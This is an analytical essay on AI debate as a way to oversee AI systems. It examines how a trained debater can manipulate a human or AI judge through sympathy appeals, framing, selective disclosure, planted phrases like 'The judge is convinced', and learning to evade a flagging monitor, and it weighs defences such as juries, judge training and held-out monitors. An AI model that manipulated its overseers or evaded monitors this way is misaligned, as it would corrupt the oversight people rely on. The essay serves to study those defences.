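A 23-bit message is too short to contain an appeal about cold children. A channel this narrow also makes the judge easier to test. If there are two kinds of logical step, and each input and output is 0 or 1, the judge can face only 16 cases when checking a step. A developer could test all of them, but could not test the roughly 10^2400 messages that fit in a kilobyte. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes a similar idea from Paul Christiano for a related training method, which is to limit what a human overseer can receive and then verify that nothing within the limit works as an attack. Programmers protect against buffer overflows similarly, by rejecting messages that are too long.

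However, few of the council's questions reduce to such steps. It comes close when it asks whether a permit covers room 14, but not when it asks whether an old inspection is still reliable or whether a small risk of collapse is acceptable. Alice also decides how to divide up the problem, so she may be able to steer the debate towards a question that the judge answers badly. *Debate is efficient with your time* lists human judgements about values and debaters with limited computing power among its open problems.

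### Restating arguments in neutral language

A third model could rewrite each argument before the judge reads it. It might change Alice's argument to: "Pupils wore coats in January, which Alice attributes to an official's delay. The drawings rate the roof for five times the panels' weight. Alice opposes further delay." This version removes the accusing question but keeps the false explanation and the misleading rating. The model could also leave out the pupils as irrelevant, but it would then be deciding part of the case, and nobody would check that decision unless the debaters could appeal.

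Nobody seems to have tested this in AI debate. *Can we trust the judge?* makes a related proposal to add a third agent that flags claims likely to exploit human biases. The judge would still read the flagged claims, so this is closer to a warning than a filter. An advantage is that the judge can disagree with a flag, whereas a judge who reads only the rewritten version can't tell what is missing.

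*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) gives some indirect evidence on how much wording matters. Four AI advocates argued 15 legal disputes before 20 versions of AI judges. Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so the merits of the cases can't explain why some won more often. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and about 90% of the time, depending on the judge. The researchers then gave every advocate a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case. If stronger advocates had been winning because they thought of better points, this should have narrowed the gap. The gap narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but the changes were small and none was significant.

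Wording may therefore account for much of the gap, but the structure of an argument or the choice of points to stress may too. A neutral restatement would remove only the effect of wording, and it wouldn't make the judges more consistent. When the researchers swapped the order of the two sides, between 11% and 58% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge.

Having a model rewrite arguments to remove persuasive language could work better than telling the judge to ignore that language. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that persuasive language influenced AI judges of mathematics solutions, and that changing the judges' instructions only partly reduced the effect. But the rewriting model also reads the persuasive language and may be susceptible to it. If the rewriting were part of training, debaters would also learn which appeals survive it. Alice, for example, would have reason to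 replace emotive adjectives with sad facts.

Tone sometimes also carries information. If Bob writes that the trusses will fail and the restatement mentions "concerns about the trusses", the judge misses the warning. The rewriting model should at least leave verified quotations unchanged, since the exact wording of a permit can decide the case.

### The cost of a narrow channel

These rules mostly apply to statements one at a time, but a debater can also mislead the judge by choosing which facts to mention. Alice can obey every rule while mentioning the old roof's rating and leaving out the east wing's age. Checking her statements won't supply the missing fact, so the judge still needs Bob to point it out. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) makes the related point that a debater with hidden goals may pursue them through what it discloses, even if it stays honest and follows the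 rules.

Framing survives rebuttal for a similar reason. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the manipulative debaters swayed judges without inventing facts. Debaters may also influence how the judge understands the question. For example, a debater might replace "Can the roof carry the panels?" with "Is there any good reason to delay?", which sounds similar but puts the burden of proof on Bob. Michael and colleagues warn that a debater could persuade a user to accept a framing that leads to an answer against the user's interests.

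A narrower channel would leave less room for manipulation, but also less room for explanation. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something even when they couldn't write out an argument in a reasonable time that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence may rest on experience. An engineer who has inspected hundreds of roofs might distrust the east wing's roof at a glance without being able to name a faulty truss.

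Small questions can also hide how pieces of evidence depend on each other. For example, two inspection reports may each pass a check even though one copied its figures from the other. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that debate may not work for research that is hard to supervise, because debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

In the earlier model, the judge was 57% confident in the truth when the evidence was 4 to 1, the manipulation was 9 to 1 and the rebuttal removed half of the manipulation. A rule that halves the manipulation in log-odds before rebuttal, to 3 to 1, raises this to 70%. If the same rule also halves the evidence, to 2 to 1, confidence falls to 54%, lower than with no rule. A rule that weakens both in the same proportion never changes which answer the judge prefers, so a useful rule has to remove proportionally more manipulation than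 evidence.

Verified quotations and cross-examination seem to do well by this standard, because an honest debater gains little from invented evidence or shifting definitions. Small final questions do well in the roof example, where one line of a permit settles the matter, but less well where the judge has to weigh many considerations.

### What the proofs assume about the judge

The mathematical guarantees for these protocols hold against any strategy a dishonest debater might use, but they depend on how the proofs represent the judge, so they do not fully answer the objection.

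In *Debate is efficient with your time*, the judge is a fixed procedure that reads a few bits and never misreads them. The prover-estimator work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* both treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers each question yes or no based only on the question. Using a fresh judge for each question would keep sympathy from carrying over from an earlier round, but it wouldn't help if the final question itself provoked sympathy.

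The prover-estimator proof also uses the oracle's answers to define which answer is correct. If people reliably say yes whenever a question mentions cold children, then yes is correct by the theorem's definition. Bob will learn to predict the mistaken answer because he loses reward if he doesn't. The protocol can then satisfy the theorem's guarantee and still train Alice to give the wrong advice about the roof.

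The guarantee that an honest Alice can win also requires stability: if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some fixed number ρ. (A July 2026 revision corrected an earlier version of this definition, which had caused an error in the main theorem.) For example, if two thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study means at most a 4% chance that the conclusion is wrong. Stability limits the effect of small error probabilities, but if the judge is always wrong about a whole class of claims, ε is 1 and the bound gives no protection.

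Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also allows for random errors, which a protocol can reduce by asking the same question several times. But the protocol still needs systematic errors to be rare.

The proofs therefore do not establish how often people err on the small questions that a trained debater would choose for them. People probably err rarely on questions about lines in permits, but nobody has measured how often they err on questions about acceptable risk or about which of two research plans is more promising.

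## Training judges and using several of them

Restricting the debaters does not make the judge harder to sway, so a developer could work on the judge instead, by selecting people who judge well, training them, or giving each case to several of them. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed studying all three experimentally. They suggested that people play the debaters, since language models could not yet hold a serious debate in plain English, while social scientists found out who judges well and why. The problem is still open. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, calls for ways to limit the systematic errors that people's biases, limited attention and moral blind spots introduce into training.

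Irving and Askell suspected that debate amplifies the judge's existing tendencies, good or bad. It could remove the bias of a judge who is willing to adjust when someone reveals it, but worsen the bias of a judge who accepts anything that confirms it. Debate would then work only for judges above some threshold of ability. They call this only an intuition, and they didn't know whether people are above the threshold. The break-even value of *r* in the earlier model is a threshold of this kind.

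*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate improved on consultancy only when the AI judge was above a certain level of capability. But the critics in the study had not been trained to win, so the result probably reflects a judge's ability to follow an argument more than its ability to resist manipulation.

### Looking for good judges

Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find or train "superjudges", based on results from forecasting. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, some amateurs predicted world events much better than their peers and many professionals did. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years, seemed less prone to cognitive biases, and did even better in teams. Brief training in probability also helped ordinary forecasters, and the benefit was still there one to two years later.

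But forecasters eventually learn whether they were right. A debate judge can get that feedback only on questions with known answers, so the skill learned there has to transfer to the questions debate is meant for, whose answers aren't known. Irving and Askell note that expertise in one subject often doesn't transfer to another, though they think the ability to evaluate arguments might.

A test for selecting judges also needs strong debaters. Someone who sees through an amateur liar may do badly against a trained one, so experimenters would have to train the debaters before measuring the judges. Experienced debaters and professional judges, the obvious candidates, may also do badly. Debating experience gave no reliable protection in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, and professional judges often failed to disregard what they had seen.

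A simpler problem arose in Irving and Askell's informal trials. In one debate about theoretical computer science, a layperson who was present throughout believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater never noticed. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions during the debate, and everyone who judged it picked the honest debater. Two debates are weak evidence, but letting judges ask questions seems sensible. The council's judge could ask what cold pupils have to do with the trusses. But Alice can also learn from the judge's questions what the judge cares about.

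### Better judgement or more suspicion

Psychologists use a method called inoculation to prepare people to resist manipulation. People see a weakened example of a manipulative technique, learn how it works, and sometimes practise refuting it or using it themselves. Before the debate, the council's judge might read a mild appeal to sympathy and an explanation of why it has no bearing on the roof. Most of the research on inoculation concerns misinformation in the news and on social media. The protection tends to fade over weeks or months without reminders. This matters less for judges than for the public, because a developer who employs judges can keep retraining them.

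Walter and Murphy's meta-analysis found simple warnings less effective than later rebuttals. Practice may help judges more than warnings do.

Researchers have also disputed whether inoculation makes people better at telling good information from bad, or just more suspicious of everything. A measure from signal detection theory separates the two. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes using it on debate judges, who would rate every smaller claim in a debate as well as picking a winner. If *H* is the share of honest arguments that a judge accepts and *F* is the share of manipulative ones, then

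*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A judge who can't tell the two kinds apart has a *d*′ of 0. The figures below are invented.

| Judge | Honest arguments accepted | Manipulative arguments accepted | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 50% | 0.84 |
| After training, more suspicious | 60% | 28% | 0.84 |
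| After training, more discerning | 80% | 28% | 1.42 |

The suspicious judge is no better at telling manipulative arguments from honest ones, and it now rejects twice as many honest arguments as before. An experimenter who tested only manipulative arguments would miss this and think both kinds of training had worked equally well. When a critic attacks a single proposal, as in the runs by Wells and colleagues, such a judge would reject more good proposals. When two debaters defend rival answers, the judge still has to pick one, so equal suspicion of both might change little. That suspicion could also do harm, as a false warning about a genuine video did in the deepfake experiments.

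Training can improve a judge's sense of when to be confident. According to *Can we trust the judge?*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Gutierrez de Blume found that such training improved people's monitoring of their own accuracy by about 0.56 standard deviations. But people who learn to assess their confidence on ordinary questions may still be overconfident after a manipulative debate, because the manipulation itself may have made them feel that they understood.

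Legal scholars have proposed checklists as a more modest aid. Chris Guthrie and colleagues recommended them to help courts rely less on intuition, and Liu and colleagues mention them, along with explicit criteria and training, as possible remedies for biased judging. Before naming a winner, the council's judge might have to write down the weight of the panels, the rating of the east wing, and the document that gives that rating, and Alice's remark about the pupils would not help with any of these items.

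A checklist should work well when somebody can say in advance what matters. It will work less well when sympathy affects how the judge fills it in, for example by making an old inspection report seem recent enough. Debaters in training would also learn to write for the checklist. That is harmless if it covers the whole question, but they could exploit anything it leaves out.

### Tricks that nobody has listed

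Inoculating a judge against a trick requires someone to know the trick beforehand. Teachers of rhetoric have catalogued false dilemmas and appeals to pity because people have used them for centuries. Debate training explores a wider range of tricks. In the runs without a critic by Kenton and colleagues, Alice learned to add remarks such as "The judge is convinced" to her solutions. A course on fallacies probably would not have prepared a judge for this.

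In the simple model, training the judge against only some tricks helps, but much less than a test on those tricks suggests. Suppose a familiar appeal favours the false answer by 9 to 1, a stranger one favours it by 5 to 1, and Bob's rebuttal removes 30% of either. Alice does better with the familiar appeal, because its remaining effect is 4.7 to 1 and the other's is 3.1 to 1. The developer then trains the judge until a rebuttal removes 80% of the familiar appeal, leaving 1.6 to 1. With evidence of 4 to 1 for the truth, a test using the familiar appeal would show the judge's confidence in the truth rising from 46% to 72%. But if Alice's training continues, she will switch to the stranger appeal, and the judge's confidence in the truth will be only 56%.

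To find manipulative tricks before judges face them in debates, developers could train an AI to persuade volunteers of false claims, study what worked, teach judges to recognise it, and repeat the process with every new generation of models. Software companies treat security flaws the same way. Judges would get practice against an opponent trained to persuade, and this is probably the only way of preparing them that could keep up with debate training.

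Using an AI to find manipulative techniques so that judges can learn to resist them has serious drawbacks. Anyone who obtained the results could use them on the public, and nobody knows whether learning to resist such techniques is easier than learning to use them. The AI might also find techniques that can't be described in terms a judge could apply. And recognising a trick doesn't always remove its effect, as the deepfake experiments showed, so telling judges about a weakness may not fix it the way a patch fixes a software flaw.

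### What a jury can average out

Several judges will sometimes be right where one is wrong. Like repeating questions in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, combining the judges' verdicts averages out random errors but not an error that most of the judges share.

The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. If seven judges decide independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

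Σ C(7, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(7 − *k*), summed over *k* = 4, 5, 6 and 7,

where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* judges out of seven. When *p* is 60%, the majority is right 71% of the time. If one manipulation lowers every judge to 40%, the majority is right only 29% of the time, which is worse than a single manipulated judge. More judges make both results more extreme. With 101 of them, the majority would be right about 98% of the time without the manipulation and about 2% of the time with it. Irving and Askell had this in mind when they warned that voting can also amplify weakly bad judgement.

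Taking a majority vote among judges can enlarge even a small effect of manipulation. If seven independent judges each had a 58.6% chance of choosing the manipulative side, the average in Liu and colleagues' experiment, that side would win 68% of the majority verdicts. The shift would grow from 8.6 percentage points to about 18.

A jury helps if the manipulation works on only some of its members. The table shows how often the majority of seven judges is right when the manipulation lowers some judges' accuracy from 60% to 40% and leaves the rest at 60%.

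| Judges swayed | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 7 | 29% |

An appeal about cold children might move parents most, and an appeal to authority might move people who trust officials, but neither would sway everyone in a varied jury. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata make the theoretical case for diverse juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues show that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argue that diverse juries might reduce the risk. They also predict that jurors with the same biases will preserve the majority's error, however many there are. They leave open how much weight a juror's confidence should get, how much diversity a jury needs, whether jurors should talk to each other, and whether people and AIs should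 serve together.

A new mixed jury for each debate would also give debaters little reason to learn tricks that work on only one judge. It would not discourage tricks that work on most people, and a majority vote does the most harm with those.

The jury theorems also assume that the question being voted on has a correct answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls their central philosophical commitment. There is a correct answer about how strong the roof is, but it is less clear whether there is one about how much risk a school should accept.

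### Five hundred human judges

Carro and colleagues tested juries with human participants. The 507 participants judged claims about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Each person first chose between a true and a false statement. One pair concerned whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or had only supported exploratory research. In the debate conditions, participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy argued for one of the statements in three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the subject.

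Debate raised individual accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = .028), while with consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, so some of its gain could come from people with wrong answers simply changing their minds. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is too small for 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing. But in a separate condition, where participants later discussed the debates with each other, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before any discussion. That gain wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests either, but together the two results make a real benefit likely.

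Carro and colleagues reanalysed the verdicts from these two conditions as if small groups had voted. Majority votes were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence gave the best result, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Most of this improvement comes from the debate, not the voting, since individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after the debate. Three fully independent judges with that accuracy would reach 67% by simple majority. The real groups gained less from voting, as we would expect if their members tended to make the same mistakes.

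Discussion didn't improve the groups' accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% after they talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. If jurors don't benefit from discussion, it seems safer to keep them apart, so that one who has fallen for an appeal can't persuade the others. A longer discussion might help, particularly if one juror had noticed a trick that the others missed.

Weighting votes by confidence works only if confident judges are more often right, as they were here. Among judges who reported at least 85% confidence, about a quarter of the total, 75% were correct. But in Liu and colleagues' experiment, confidence was slightly correlated with choosing the manipulative side. With judges like those, weighting would increase the effect of the manipulation. Suppose two jurors resist Alice's appeal and vote for Bob with confidence of 45 and 40, and a third votes for Alice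 with confidence of 95. Bob would win a simple vote, but weighting by confidence would make Alice the winner, 95 to 85.

The debaters may explain why the experiments had different results. Unlike Liu and colleagues, Carro and colleagues gave both debaters the same instructions. They also trained neither, so no debater had learned what makes a juror wrongly certain. Their results support using juries against ordinary error, but it is not yet known whether weighted voting would work against a debater trained to defeat it. A developer could test this by checking whether jurors' confidence still predicts their accuracy when they judge such debaters.

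Juries also require a lot of human labour. Irving and Askell thought that aligning an advanced system might take millions of short human judgements. At fifteen minutes each, a million judgements take 250,000 hours. If seven people judge every case, the total is 1.75 million hours, or nearly 900 years of full-time work. Developers will therefore be tempted to use panels of AI judges instead.

### Panels of AI judges

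AI judges benefited less from debate in the same experiments. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not quite significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably already knew many of the facts and had little to gain.

To study shared errors, Carro and colleagues told some AI judges to hold a true general belief about the subject and others to hold a false one. They formed panels of three or seven in which one group outnumbered the other by one. In panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, voting mostly preserved the majority's view, and using seven judges instead of three made no significant difference. When three copies had to reach a consensus through discussion, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels that started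 with a correct majority gave it up.

In these uniform panels, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one. With three judges, 25.8% of correct minority judges switched, compared with 17.7% of mistaken ones. With seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The pattern reversed in mixed panels. With seven judges, 11.1% of correct minority judges switched, compared with 27.8% of mistaken ones. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%.

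This supports Voudouris and colleagues' case for diversity, with some caveats. The mixed panels combined different models with different invented personalities, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Carro and colleagues also didn't test voting in mixed panels. And they planted the false beliefs through instructions, whereas a debater would exploit errors the models already share.

Different models do have many errors in common. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine AI judges went wrong on the same items. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth when the average correlation between their errors is *ρ*:

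*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

The average correlation *ρ* between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.18 independent ones. As the number of judges *k* grows, the equivalent number *n* approaches 1/*ρ*, so even a thousand judges of this sort would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, even though nobody was trying to mislead them. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A debater in training would gain the most from looking for items like these, because no vote among the nine could correct the error.

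Training the judge together with the debaters might give them a less stable target to manipulate. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes experiments modelled on the 2018 game with handwritten digits. The judge was either frozen or kept learning from the arguments it saw. With a frozen judge, consultancy became less accurate as the arguing agent grew more capable, while debate's accuracy held steady. However, debate was hardly more accurate than an average of the same judge's verdicts on randomly masked images. With judges that kept learning, consultancy did about as well as debate, so an opponent may be useful partly because it compensates for a judge that never learns. But training these judges relied on the experimenters knowing the right answers.

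### An assistant that reads first

An AI assistant could also read each statement before the judge does and flag anything manipulative. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes training this assistant on data from more than 130 classic psychology tasks, showing how people tend to go wrong. The assistant would give each claim a risk score based on features such as framing or absolute language. If the score passed a threshold, perhaps 0.7, the system would either withhold the claim or show it with a warning and ask the judge to reconsider. Nobody has run the experiment, and one acknowledged risk is that the assistant might flag too much or too little.

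False alarms could be a serious problem if manipulation is uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 statements are manipulative, and the assistant flags 90% of those and 10% of the honest ones. It will flag 45 manipulative statements and 95 honest ones, so about two thirds of its warnings will be wrong. Judges may then learn to ignore the warnings, or may distrust honest debaters who write vividly. The 90% and 10% rates are also optimistic, because Smith and colleagues' classifier did badly at identifying a chatbot's tactics from its text alone.

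Unlike Bob, the assistant doesn't gain from an accusation, so a judge has more reason to believe it. Its warning also doesn't use up any of Bob's words. Its job is easier than the judge's, since it only has to recognise a kind of move and not decide the case. A developer can test it on thousands of labelled examples and replace it when it fails.

But the assistant reads the same persuasive text and may be swayed by it, as the rewriting model described earlier might. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied models that train on their own verdicts without a correct answer for comparison. Once a judge has seen a proposed answer, its verdict on that answer doesn't reliably track correctness, so training can make answers more convincing without making them more accurate. An assistant's verdict that a statement is fair could be unreliable in the same way.

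If the assistant's flags affect the reward, the debaters will learn to avoid them. Some will argue honestly, as intended, but others will find manipulations that the assistant misses, and the judge may trust those more because no warning appeared. An assistant built from the same model as the debaters would be especially vulnerable, since it might mistake a manipulative appeal for ordinary good writing, just as Bob might.

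A developer could keep a second assistant out of training, so that no debater was rewarded for evading it. It would only count suspicious statements in finished debates, and people would check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged statements. If the training assistant flagged less and less manipulation while the second flagged more, the developer would have reason to think the debaters were learning to evade detection. This would fail if both assistants missed the same kinds of manipulation, which is likely for two language models, so the people checking would need to look most closely at debates where the judge changed sides and neither assistant had flagged anything.
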